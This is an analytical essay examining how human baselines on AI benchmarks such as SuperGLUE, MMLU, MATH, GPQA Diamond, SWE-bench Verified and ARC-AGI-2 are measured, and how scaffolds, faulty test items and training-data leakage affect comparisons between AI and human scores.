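For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues took the human scores on four of the eight tasks from earlier papers and hired crowd workers for the other four. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that people and systems were mostly scored on different numbers of test questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 of the 3,245 test questions, about 3%, while the systems answered all of them.

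A random sample of 100 questions doesn't favour people or AI systems, but it is noisy. People scored 89.0% on BoolQ, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The best system's score of 92.4% is within that margin, so BoolQ alone can't show that the system was better than people. These errors partly cancel out in an average over eight tasks, so the overall baseline of 89.8 is more precise than the baselines for individual tasks.

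Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a news-reading task, to $23.75 for the workers Wang and colleagues hired. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have led to careless work and so to low human scores. This is plausible, but they did not test it by paying some workers more.

Their evidence of faulty answer keys is stronger. One question in MultiRC, another reading task, asks what factors change the motion of an object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader who marks both the same way will lose a point.

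### Averages, votes and best performers

Researchers can get different baselines from the same set of human answers. Suppose five workers each answer the same five yes-or-no questions:

| Worker | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | 60% |
| B | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 60% |
| C | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 60% |
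| D | right | right | right | wrong | right | 80% |
| E | right | right | right | right | right | 100% |
| Majority vote | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |

The average worker scores 72%, the majority vote scores 80% and the best worker scores 100%. On a longer test with the same pattern, an AI system that scored 76% would be above the average worker but below the majority vote.

Voting helps most when people make different mistakes. If each of five workers is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. Real groups fall in between, because some questions are hard for almost everyone.

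For example, *SWAG* (2018), which introduced the predecessor of HellaSwag, reports that the combined answers of five crowd workers were 88% correct, better than an in-house expert working alone. Nangia and Bowman note that BERT later outperformed individual experts on SWAG, but a single expert's score is a lower baseline than the combined score of five crowd workers.

Declerck and colleagues found that SuperGLUE uses both methods. Most of its tasks use a majority vote, but WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, uses the average of individual scores. That average was 80%, and the leading systems still scored about 77%. A majority vote would probably have widened the gap.

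A majority vote would not have fixed every item, though. Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. One item compares "line" in a sentence about a dead telephone line with "line" in "a dedicated line". The correct answer in the key is that the meaning is the same, but 14 of the 25 people said it was different, so their majority vote would have counted as a human error.

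### How much a rough baseline can support

A rough human baseline is good enough while machines are far from matching it. In 1995 a leading speech recogniser got 43% of the words in Switchboard wrong, which was 7 to 11 times the human error rate, depending on which of the three human figures is right. By 2015 IBM's system was down to 8.0%, between 1.4 and 2 times the human rate. The disagreement over the human figure affects the last part of the chart, and so the date when machines matched humans, but it hardly changes the preceding twenty years.

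Several systems also scored well above the human baselines. In 2020 the best F1 scores were 95.4 on SQuAD 1.1 and 93.0 on SQuAD 2.0, each about four points above the human score. By the time of Declerck and colleagues' review, the best system on MultiRC scored 7.8 points above humans, and the human baseline had dropped to 30th place on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that language models are superhuman, but that they can't show people are still better either. This is fair as a conclusion about language ability, since a system can gain points by learning patterns in the answer key, but it is too cautious about the scores themselves, at least on SQuAD 2.0. For that test, workers answered every question and the researchers took the majority answer, which usually gives a higher human score than a single worker's answers. Systems still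 passed the human score in 10 months, compared with 25 months on SQuAD 1.1, where each human answer came from one worker. An easier human baseline therefore can't explain why systems passed the human score sooner on SQuAD 2.0.

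## Human baselines in the newer series, from MMLU to computer-use agents

The older human baselines are rough, but almost all of them come from people who took the test, which isn't true of all the newer ones. MMLU's human level is an estimate, the MATH baseline appears to rest on one contestant's answers to 20 problems, and Stanford HAI doesn't say beside its chart what number it uses for human performance on SWE-bench Verified.

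| Benchmark | Human figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.8% | An estimate, partly from published exam results |
| GSM8K | None measured | The designers expected a bright pupil to solve everything |
| HumanEval | None measured | The designers wrote a solution to each exercise |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 67.7% or 94.4% | The average rater or the best rater |
| MATH | 40% to 90% | Six university students, 20 problems |
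| GPQA Diamond | 81.2%, later 69.7% | Experts who helped select the questions, then other experts |
| MMMU | 76.2% to 88.6% | 90 final-year college students |
| AIME | None stated beside the chart | Unknown |
| OSWorld | About 72% | Computer science students |
| SWE-bench Verified | None stated beside the chart | Unknown |

### Human levels that nobody measured

MMLU has questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra, and no one is an expert in all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore estimated expert accuracy one subject at a time. When questions came from a real exam with published results, they used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. They guessed the accuracy for questions without such results, and the average came to 89.8%.

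The MMLU paper also included a measured human score. Crowd workers from Mechanical Turk got 34.5% right, while GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the same paper, so AI was already above the only measured human score when MMLU appeared. AI did not pass the estimated score for human experts until December 2023, when Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had outperformed them with 90.0%. The margin was 0.2 points over an estimate that was partly guesswork. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4% nine months earlier, so if the estimate is four points too high, AI passed the expert level in March 2023.

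The 2021 papers that introduced GSM8K and HumanEval report no human test. GSM8K's designers wrote that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem, which is reasonable, though pupils also make arithmetic mistakes. HumanEval's designers wrote 164 programming exercises by hand, with a solution for each. Anyone who charts either test against human performance therefore has to choose a human score. The obvious choice is 100%, but this works against AI, because AI can then match the human score but never exceed it.

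AIME is a stranger case, because thousands of people take it every year. It is a 15-problem exam for American school students who did well in an earlier contest. A typical entrant solves about a third of the problems, and the strongest solve nearly all of them. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the AI Index chapter that contains the chart, doesn't give a human level for AIME in its pages on mathematics. Either 35% or 90% would be a defensible approximate human level, and AI systems passed the two at quite different times.

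### Several human scores to choose from

For MATH's human baseline, six university students had one hour to solve 20 of its problems, doing all calculations by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and three others solved 13, 14 and 15. The remaining two, who had strong competition records, solved 18 each. One of them had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

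The Stanford chart evidently uses the gold medallist's score of 90% as the human baseline for MATH. The best AI result in the MATH paper was 6.9%, and dividing that by 90% gives about 8%, which is where the line starts in MUFG's copy of the chart. The medallist answered 18 of 20 problems correctly, and with so few problems, that score is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The medallist lost points only to arithmetic slips, which an extra half hour might well have fixed.

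The choice of student as the baseline matters far more than the sampling error. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on MATH in June 2022, above the score of the student who disliked mathematics. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% in September 2024, on a 500-problem sample. The date when models reached "human level" on this test therefore shifts by more than two years depending on whether the baseline is that student or one of the best young mathematicians in the world.

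Suzgun and colleagues, who assembled BBH in 2022, reported human scores of 67.7% for the average rater and 94.4% for the best rater on each task. OpenAI's Codex scored 73.9% in the same paper, so a model had already passed the average rater when the benchmark was introduced. In June 2024, Anthropic reported 93.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still below the best-rater score. The 94.4% may not be any one person's score, since a different rater can be the best on each of the 23 tasks.

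For MMMU, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 final-year college students, three for each of 30 subjects, and let them use textbooks but not the internet. They published a worst score of 76.2%, a middle score of 82.6% and a best score of 88.6%. Stanford HAI draws its human baseline at the best score. AI passed the worst score in September 2024, when OpenAI reported 78.2% for o1, and had passed the middle score by November 2025, when GPT-5.1 scored 83.2%. In February 2026 the leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was just below the best score, at 88.2%.

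The opening summary of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* says that several models "now meet or exceed human baselines" on multimodal reasoning, among other things. On MMMU, the gap is 0.4 points, small enough to call a tie, which supports "meet" but not "exceed". The chapter labels this baseline "human expert", but it comes from undergraduates with their textbooks open.

OSWorld has one of the better baselines in this group. People attempted its 369 computer tasks under realistic conditions and solved about 72%, with a median time of roughly two minutes per task. Xie and colleagues, who designed the test, chose computer science students who had basic computer skills but hadn't used the particular programs before. People who use spreadsheets every day would probably do better on the spreadsheet tasks. The 72% figure also comes from the original version of the test.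 Its maintainers repaired several hundred faults in July 2025, and developers now mostly report scores on the repaired version, for which the human figure may be too low.

### GPQA Diamond and the experts who chose the questions

In November 2023, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question. Two other specialists in the same field then answered it in turn, and the writer could revise it in between. Three skilled people from other fields also tried each question, with full web access, and spent more than half an hour on it on average.

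The Diamond set consists of the 198 questions on which both specialists agreed with the answer key and most of the outsiders were wrong. Specialists who answered wrongly but then recognised their own mistake were sometimes counted as agreeing, so the specialists' score on the set is 81.2% rather than 100%. The Stanford chart uses this score as its human line.

The designers used the same answers to choose the questions and to score the specialists, which inflates the human score. Suppose there are 100 questions, and any specialist has a 70% chance of getting each one right. Two specialists will both be right on about 49 of them. If the designers keep only those 49, the two specialists score 100% on the finished test, but a third specialist will still get about 70%.

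Real questions differ in difficulty, and the filter also tends to keep the easier and clearer ones, so part of the rise is genuine. In the GPQA paper, the whole effect was about 16 points. The specialists scored 65% on the unfiltered pool of 546 questions and about 81% on the Diamond questions.

A better measurement needs specialists who had no part in the selection. OpenAI provided one in September 2024, when it announced its o1 model. It recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored 69.7%. OpenAI did not say how many people it tested, how long they had, or what they were paid for a right answer. It also had an interest in a low score, since it was announcing a model that beat them. Still, 69.7% is about what one would expect from a fresh group under the selection argument, a little above 65% and well below 81.2%.

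| Human figure | First AI score above it | Time since the test came out |
|---|---|---|
| 69.7% (OpenAI's recruits) | o1, about 78%, September 2024 | 10 months |
| 81.2% (specialists who checked the questions) | o3, 87.7%, late 2024 | 13 months |

The baseline is inflated by more than 11 points, but this delays the crossing by only about three months because AI scores were rising so fast in 2024. It has a more visible effect on the height of the line afterwards. Stanford HAI gives the best accuracy in 2025 as 93%, which is 115% of the chart's human baseline but would be 133% of the score that OpenAI's recruits got.

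Both figures combine results from specialists who each answered questions from a single field, while a model answers questions from all three. A physicist who took the whole test would probably score closer to the outsiders on the biology and chemistry questions. The outsiders got only about 22% on this set, slightly worse than guessing. "Above the human baseline" on GPQA Diamond therefore means above a panel of specialists who each stay in their own field. Models now score well above this high baseline.

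### SWE-bench Verified and the missing denominator

SWE-bench Verified scores rose fastest on the 2026 Stanford chart, and this rise supports the report's first headline finding, that AI capability is accelerating. In the list of main findings, Stanford HAI writes that scores went within a year from 60% of the human baseline to "near 100%" of it. The chapter has nearly the same sentence without the baseline, though the surrounding paragraph mentions it. The web summary doesn't mention the baseline at all, so its readers will naturally conclude that AI can now fix nearly every fault in the test.

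It can't, or couldn't at that point. Later in the same chapter, Stanford HAI reports raw scores, and the leader in February 2026 was Claude 4.5 Opus with about 76.8%. Almost a quarter of the faults were still unrepaired. Both statements can be true if the human baseline is well below 100%, and the ratio formula shows how far below:

| Assumed human baseline | A raw score of 76.8% would appear as | Raw score that would appear as 60% |
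|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 85% | 54% |
| 80% | 96% | 48% |
| 77% | about 100% | 46% |

A score of 76.8% is "near 100%" of the human baseline only if that baseline is roughly 77% to 80%, and the chapter doesn't give the figure. The chart's footnote explains the division without listing the numbers, the SWE-bench pages give only model scores, and the chapter's appendix describes only where the scores come from. Stanford HAI publishes the data behind its charts separately, and that is the first place to look for the baseline before using this line.

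It isn't clear who could have supplied a human success rate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how 93 software developers reviewed the test items, with three people reading each one to judge whether the description of the fault was clear and the automatic checks were fair. The developers didn't repair the faults, so the review didn't measure how often humans succeed. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the items are still defective, which would limit a careful human to a score of perhaps 90% to 95%.

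The starting point is just as puzzling. Whatever the baseline is, a rise from 60% to nearly 100% of it means the raw score rose by about two-thirds. If the final score was about 77%, the 2024 score must have been between 46% and 49%. That range fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic reported at 49% in October 2024, but not the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3 that December. The previous year's AI Index had used the o3 score as the best result of 2024.

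On GPQA Diamond, the 2026 chapter credits o3 with a late-2024 result. If it had done the same on SWE-bench Verified, the top score would have risen from 71.7% to about 77% over the year. With a human baseline of 80%, the line would have gone from 90% to 96% of the baseline, and the steepest line on the chart would have been one of the flattest. There may be a good reason for leaving o3 out, perhaps that OpenAI hadn't yet released it, but the reader can't tell. Until Stanford HAI states the baseline and the 2024 score, this line is weak evidence of anything except that raw scores went up.

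A human baseline of 100% would be easy to defend for SWE-bench Verified, because every item comes from a fault that a real developer repaired. But unlike a score of 100% on an exam, this doesn't mean that any one person solved every item.

### What "100%" means on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Neither family of charts includes it, but people often cite it, with a human score of 100%, as a test that is easy for humans and hard for AI.

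ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, explains the 100% human score on its summary page, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). To be included, a puzzle had to be solved by at least "two people in two attempts or less", and about 9 or 10 people tried each one. The 100% therefore results from the rule for choosing puzzles, and it would have been the same however hard the puzzles were, as long as enough of them met this requirement.

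Quite hard puzzles can pass this rule. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is 56%, so the puzzle is more likely than not to count as one that humans can solve.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give the detailed results. They tested 407 people in a conference room, in sessions of 90 minutes. Each person received $115 to $150 for coming and $5 for every puzzle solved. Most puzzles have one grid to complete and about a third have more, so the paper counts success in several ways:

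| What is counted | Human result |
|---|---|
| Attempts at single grids, all candidate puzzles | 62% |
| Attempts at single grids, after selection | 66% |
| Attempts grouped by puzzle, after selection | 75% |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

The rise from 62% to 66% is a smaller case of the GPQA effect, since the testers' own answers decided which puzzles stayed in. There is also a mismatch in the last row. A puzzle passed the first screening if two people solved "one or more" of its grids, while an AI system gets credit only for completing all of them. Chollet and colleagues describe a later check in which two people completed every puzzle in the evaluation sets, so the mismatch probably matters little.

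The most useful human figure for comparison with AI is the average score on the puzzles used to test AI systems. ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the page that accompanies the puzzle data, gives 66% for the 120 public evaluation puzzles. The semi-private set used for commercial models is equally difficult for people, to within about one percentage point. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the average as 60%. The sources don't explain the difference, but both averages are well below 100%.

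Even these averages may understate human ability. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle that lasted more than five seconds as an attempt. Testers were paid per solution and had 90 minutes, so they had good reason to skip any puzzle that looked slow to solve, and every skip after five seconds counted as a failure. People who had to stay with each puzzle would presumably have solved more of them.

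No single tester could have come near the 100%, because the 407 people attempted an average of about 33 grids each, out of 1,848, for a total of 13,405 attempts. The human scores for the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, came instead from two people who each took the whole private set and scored 97% and 98%. Comparing 98% for the old test with 100% for the new one can make the new one look slightly easier for people, although its designers deliberately made it harder.

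In May 2025 the best AI systems scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, below humans whichever human figure one uses. By February 2026, whether AI had passed humans on the test depended on the figure. Stanford HAI lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6%, which is above the average tester on every count in the table but below the 100% human figure. The average reflects a typical person working quickly for a small reward. The 100% figure pools the successes of ten people, and the equivalent for an AI system would be to get credit for any puzzle it solved in at least two of ten tries.

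ARC Prize used the 100% honestly, to show that ordinary people can solve every puzzle, and two independent solvers per puzzle are decent evidence of that. But the figure isn't a score, so it shouldn't be plotted on the same axis as scores.

### What the reviews found and recommend

Two reviews suggest that these cases are typical. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of general-purpose AI models and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. They drew on measurement theory to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines, and condensed the recommendations into a checklist for researchers to fill in before publishing.

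The second review, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers tests in which a model answers questions about images. It examines the 101 reports behind the benchmarks in a widely used testing toolkit. Only 49 of the reports gave a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't say how many people had taken part. Only one report mentioned a time limit for its human testers, and only one gave the screen resolution. As the review notes, this is a gap in the documentation. The original studies may have been careful, but the reports don't give enough detail to check.

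To measure how much such details matter, they then took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and gave them to 120 people under four conditions. The image stayed on screen either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person liked, and the question came either before or after the image.

| Viewing condition | Human accuracy (online participants) |
|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds, question afterwards | 66.9% |
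| 80 milliseconds, question first | 68.7% |
| Unlimited time, question afterwards | 75.8% |
| Unlimited time, question first | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 outscored the people in the first row and only 6 outscored those in the last. On one benchmark, human accuracy varied by 24 points depending on the conditions.

The first row is an extreme, though, since no benchmark designer would let people see a picture for less than a tenth of a second and call the result human performance. The realistic choice is between the last two rows, which differ by about 5 points. That is still larger than many of the margins by which AI systems have passed a human baseline.

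The result for V*, a test about small details in large photographs, is more worrying. Its published human score is 98.95%, but under the most favourable of the four conditions people got 60.6%, on questions where guessing gives 50%. The likely reason is that participants couldn't zoom in, so the detail they needed was too small to see. With a magnifying tool, the same people might have come close to the published score. Without a description of the original set-up, there is no way to know which of the two scores is the fair comparison.

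Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and setting no time limit on viewing, since that is closest to how a model takes the test. People and models should get the same items, answer options and scoring. In a separate group of 33 people, restoring the original two to five options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. People should be able to zoom in where small details matter. The report should also state the viewing conditions, the number of people per item, and how much they agreed.

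These remedies would have prevented only some of the problems with the newer lines. With a checklist, Stanford HAI would have had to print its SWE-bench baseline. GPQA Diamond needs a second group of specialists to answer the finished test under documented conditions, and MATH needs more human test-takers. But documentation will not settle whether the human line should represent the average person, a good one or the best.

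ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 people who played ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2. Players score higher by using fewer actions. ARC Prize previously used the second-best human player as its baseline but now uses the median player. Because the median player needs more actions, an AI system now gets a higher score relative to humans for the same play.

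## What the AI side of each line records

Each line compares a series of record scores from different AI systems with one fixed human score. Contextual AI found its scores on Papers with Code, a website that listed published results by benchmark. Stanford HAI takes scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements.

Plotting only record scores pushes a line up slightly, because every test score contains some luck. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives results for one open model, gpt-oss, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and settings. Its average scores ran from 74% to 80%, and repeating a single set-up produced about as much variation. A line of record scores would keep the 80% and drop the 74%, and because it never falls, a lucky score stays on the chart until a better one replaces it. On a test of 198 questions, this raises the line by a few points, which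 can change the date when it narrowly passes the human score but can't produce a climb of forty points.

### From specialists to general models

Most systems on the older lines were built for one task. IBM's Switchboard system, for example, could only transcribe telephone calls. A benchmark usually came with a training set, a large collection of similar items with their answers, and developers trained their systems on it before the test. The newer lines mostly track general language models, which receive the question in ordinary words and perhaps a few worked examples.

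Training on a benchmark's own data raises a model's score a lot. BERT gained 14 points on the Quora questions in GLUE from training on most of their data. Researchers who switched from training to prompting gave up this advantage, so the change in method, if anything, makes progress look slower on the newer lines.

The move from specialist to general models also makes crossing the human baseline on a newer line more impressive. A specialist model that beat people on one old test was no use on the others until someone retrained it. Stanford HAI, by contrast, lists a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 61.4% on OSWorld and at least 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified. But some specialisation has returned in the software around the model, which developers can tune to a particular test.

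### One model, several scores

Each task in SWE-bench Verified requires a model to fix a fault in a program by searching its files, editing them and running checks. The model works through a scaffold, a separate program that gives it tools and passes back the results. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) lists three models whose scores changed considerably with the scaffold. gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) adds a fourth.

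| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent scaffold) | 33.2% (Agentless scaffold) |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% (no custom scaffold) | 70.2% (custom scaffold) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% (Epoch AI's scaffold) | 76.3% (reported by OpenAI) |

Epoch AI had the same problem with its own results. On 12 February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, the environments in which the models work, and the limits on how much text they can process. It then retested the key models and reports that performance improved "significantly", although the models were the same. Its default graph now leaves out all the earlier runs. A line joining the old runs to the new ones would have jumped in February because of the upgrades.

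The charts take the best score, so they reflect improvements in scaffolding as well as in models. This is appropriate for measuring what AI systems can do, since people use models through a scaffold, but it overstates how fast the models themselves are improving, and nobody has worked out by how much. Some scaffolds also make several attempts at a task and submit the most promising one, which raises both the score and the cost.

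A bad set-up lowers a model's score. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to operate the tools at all, and each such run counted as a failure. DeepSeek's 33% therefore probably reflects how badly the model and the tools fitted together more than how well it programs. The company that hosts a model can also lower its score. When Epoch AI ran open models through different hosts, some hosts cut answers short or returned error messages, which Epoch AI scored as wrong answers. MiniMax, an AI developer, reported that the same model's score on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated user, differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to it.

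Scores on exam-style tests vary less with the prompt, but the AI line often crosses the human line by less than that variation. According to Stanford HAI, using different prompts changes MMLU scores by around 4% to 5%. Google's Gemini Ultra passed the expert estimate on that test by only 0.2 points, so a differently worded prompt could have delayed the crossing.

Developers often leave out tasks that don't run on their computers, but this makes little difference to the scores. OpenAI scored some models on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16, and calculated that doing so would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

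### Scores that companies report

Many of the newer points come from the company that built the model. Stanford HAI says it "assumes that company-reported results are accurate", but in the same chapter it warns that models have sometimes done worse in independent tests. It also mentions critics who said Meta had used special variants of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards and might have trained on test data. Meta disputed this.

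The independent score for DeepSeek in the table is 33%, far below the company's 57.6%. The two tests used different scaffolds, so the gap isn't evidence of dishonesty. Company and independent scores agree quite well on GPQA Diamond, a simpler test. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own runs for one leading model from each of eight developers. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, with 69.8% reported and 67% measured.

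None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged about one point higher. Because each measurement had a standard error of two to three points, this comparison would have detected an inflation of ten points but could easily have missed the smaller effect of favorable rounding or a lucky run.

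So the assumption is reasonable for multiple-choice tests. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, a company's score is better read as the result under conditions that suit its model. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the alternative of giving every model the same bare scaffold. This is fairer for ranking models but can understate what each could do with better tools.

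Stanford HAI's chapter mixes the two kinds of score. The leading score on its SWE-bench pages, 76.8% in February 2026, is lower than the score its timeline gives for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the February 2026 record as 80.9%. The 76.8% most likely comes from a leaderboard that uses a uniform scaffold, and the other two scores from companies' own tests. If so, the height at which the line on the human-comparison chart ends could depend on which kind of score it uses.

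### Faulty items and the 42% figure

Some test items have a wrong answer key, or wording that allows several answers. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and its line flattens there. People who take the same test lose the same points, so a measured human baseline falls too. These errors distort the comparison more where the human level is assumed to be 100%, as it may be for GSM8K, because even a perfect system stays below that level.

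One of Stanford HAI's chapter highlights reports "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations", with the highest share of faulty items in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. A rate that high would make the test badly flawed. It would also be very odd, because the best models get nearly all of GSM8K right, and to do that they would have to reproduce hundreds of mistakes in the answer key.

The number comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Truong, Tu and colleagues looked for a quick way to find bad items. They collected the answers of 90 language models to 997 GSM8K questions. Models that do well elsewhere should also do better on a sound question, so a question that strong models miss and weak models get right is suspicious. They ranked the questions by how poorly each fitted this pattern and gave the worst 50 to an expert in mathematics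 assessment.

Their measure of success is precision at 50, the share of those 50 questions that the expert found faulty. Each question adds 2%, so every possible value is an even number. The bars in Stanford HAI's graph, labelled "Precision@50", include 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible as shares of 50 but make sense as counts. Truong and colleagues print the number of faulty questions beside each bar, and their highest precision is 84%, or 42 out of 50. Stanford HAI appears to have copied the counts and added a percent sign.

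The 42 faulty questions came from the 50 that looked worst, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate for the whole test. For that, Truong and colleagues cite earlier reviewers who labelled 88 of the 997 questions faulty, or about 9%, and their own expert found 16 more. Elsewhere in the paper they give the rate as approximately 5%, which doesn't match 88 out of 997. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, a news article about the same paper, gives it as "as many as one in twenty". A fair reading is somewhere between 5% and 10%.

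Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work gives a higher figure, which isn't a mistake. It reports that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, but about 28 of those 30 were sound questions with a bad automatic grader. In one, a child buys popsicles and ice cream bars for a total of $7, and the grader marked "$7.00" wrong. These grading faults come from HELM, the leaderboard that supplied the answers, and a developer who uses a better grader won't have them.

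Faults like this make scores understate ability, and they can affect strong models most. A few bad questions hardly matter when a model gets half the test wrong, but they may cause most of the remaining errors once it gets 95% right. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before reviewers revised the test, and second from the top afterwards.

### When models have seen the answers

SWE-bench Verified also has faulty items. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), which make up 16% of the whole test.

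In 49 of the 82 tasks, the hidden checks require a detail that a correct repair doesn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation in the code, and the checks reject any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. In another 26, the checks test for extra features that aren't in the description. Since o3 consistently solved the remaining 362 tasks, those can't lower the maximum score. Someone who followed every description exactly would therefore score roughly 84%.

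Brand and Denain produced Epoch AI's lower estimate of 5% to 10%. They examined 40 tasks that the top five systems had all failed, judged 14 of them invalid, and extended that rate to the rest. OpenAI's figure is probably better because it examined more than three times as many tasks, with more reviewers on each.

Leakage occurs when the text a model learned from contains test items or their answers. SWE-bench is very exposed to leakage because its tasks come from public software projects and the human repairs are online. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One requires a setting named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a setting of that name in about version 4.1.

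The 31 suspicious successes account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the SWE-bench Verified record had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. This doesn't show that the whole gain came from memorization, because earlier record holders may also have memorized answers, and a model can sometimes predict a new function's name from the project's conventions.

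OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for memorized material, with up to 15 rounds per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human repair or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini did it from the task's identification number alone. This is direct evidence that parts of the test had leaked into the models' training data, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks affected, and the effect on the models' scores is unknown.

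OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software ..." and stopped reporting scores on it. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

Scores kept rising anyway. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% in a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, which means it failed 19 of the 500 tasks. It therefore passed at least 63 of the 82 faulty tasks, whose hidden checks could easily reject a correct repair. The score alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the answers, whether it had become very good at guessing what the checks require, or whether OpenAI's reviewers judged the tasks too severely.

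Leakage raises the newest scores on a line most, because those models learned from text written after the test came out, and it leaves the human baseline unchanged. But most of the rise on SWE-bench, from 49% in October 2024 to about 75% the following summer, happened while plenty of sound tasks were still unsolved. OpenAI itself says the test gave a strong signal of progress in its early period. The rise to 75% is probably mostly real, but gains above 80% are a poor guide to how much better the models became at programming.

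## How benchmarks are chosen and where their lines begin

A line on these charts starts at the first AI score on a test, and the test's designers have a lot of control over that score. A test on which current models get nearly everything right is no use for measuring the next ones, so designers look for items that models get wrong. A low first score therefore partly reflects how well they found hard items, and it doesn't measure how far AI was from people at the ability the test is named after.

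### Tests built from what models get wrong

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues looked for whole tasks that were beyond the systems of 2019 but that most college-educated English speakers could do. They asked other researchers for proposals, received about 30, and set aside some with licensing or format problems. They tested the rest on a BERT system and on people, then dropped any task that was too easy for the system or too hard for people without long training. They also kept the two hardest tasks from GLUE.

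This selection widened the gap between BERT and humans. On GLUE, BERT had scored 80.2, which was 6.9 points below the human average of 87.1. On SuperGLUE, a version of BERT with some extra training was 18.3 points behind.

Suzgun and colleagues made BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) in a similar way. From the more than 200 tasks in BIG-Bench, they kept 23 on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. Codex beat the average rater in the paper's own experiments, so the gap had closed before the paper was published.

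If the starting score is the best AI result in the paper and the human level is the average rater's score, the gap score formula starts the line at +1 instead of −1. Our World in Data starts its BBH line below the human level, like all its others, so it must have used a lower starting score or a higher human score, such as that of the best raters.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of academic subjects, written by experts around the world. Leading models tried each question before its writer could submit it, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. Two rounds of human review followed. In early 2025 the best system scored 8.8%.

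Phan and colleagues present the low scores as evidence of a significant gap between models and human experts. There surely was a gap, but these scores can't show how big it was, because questions that the models could answer had been removed. A model used to screen questions in this way will score badly however capable it is.

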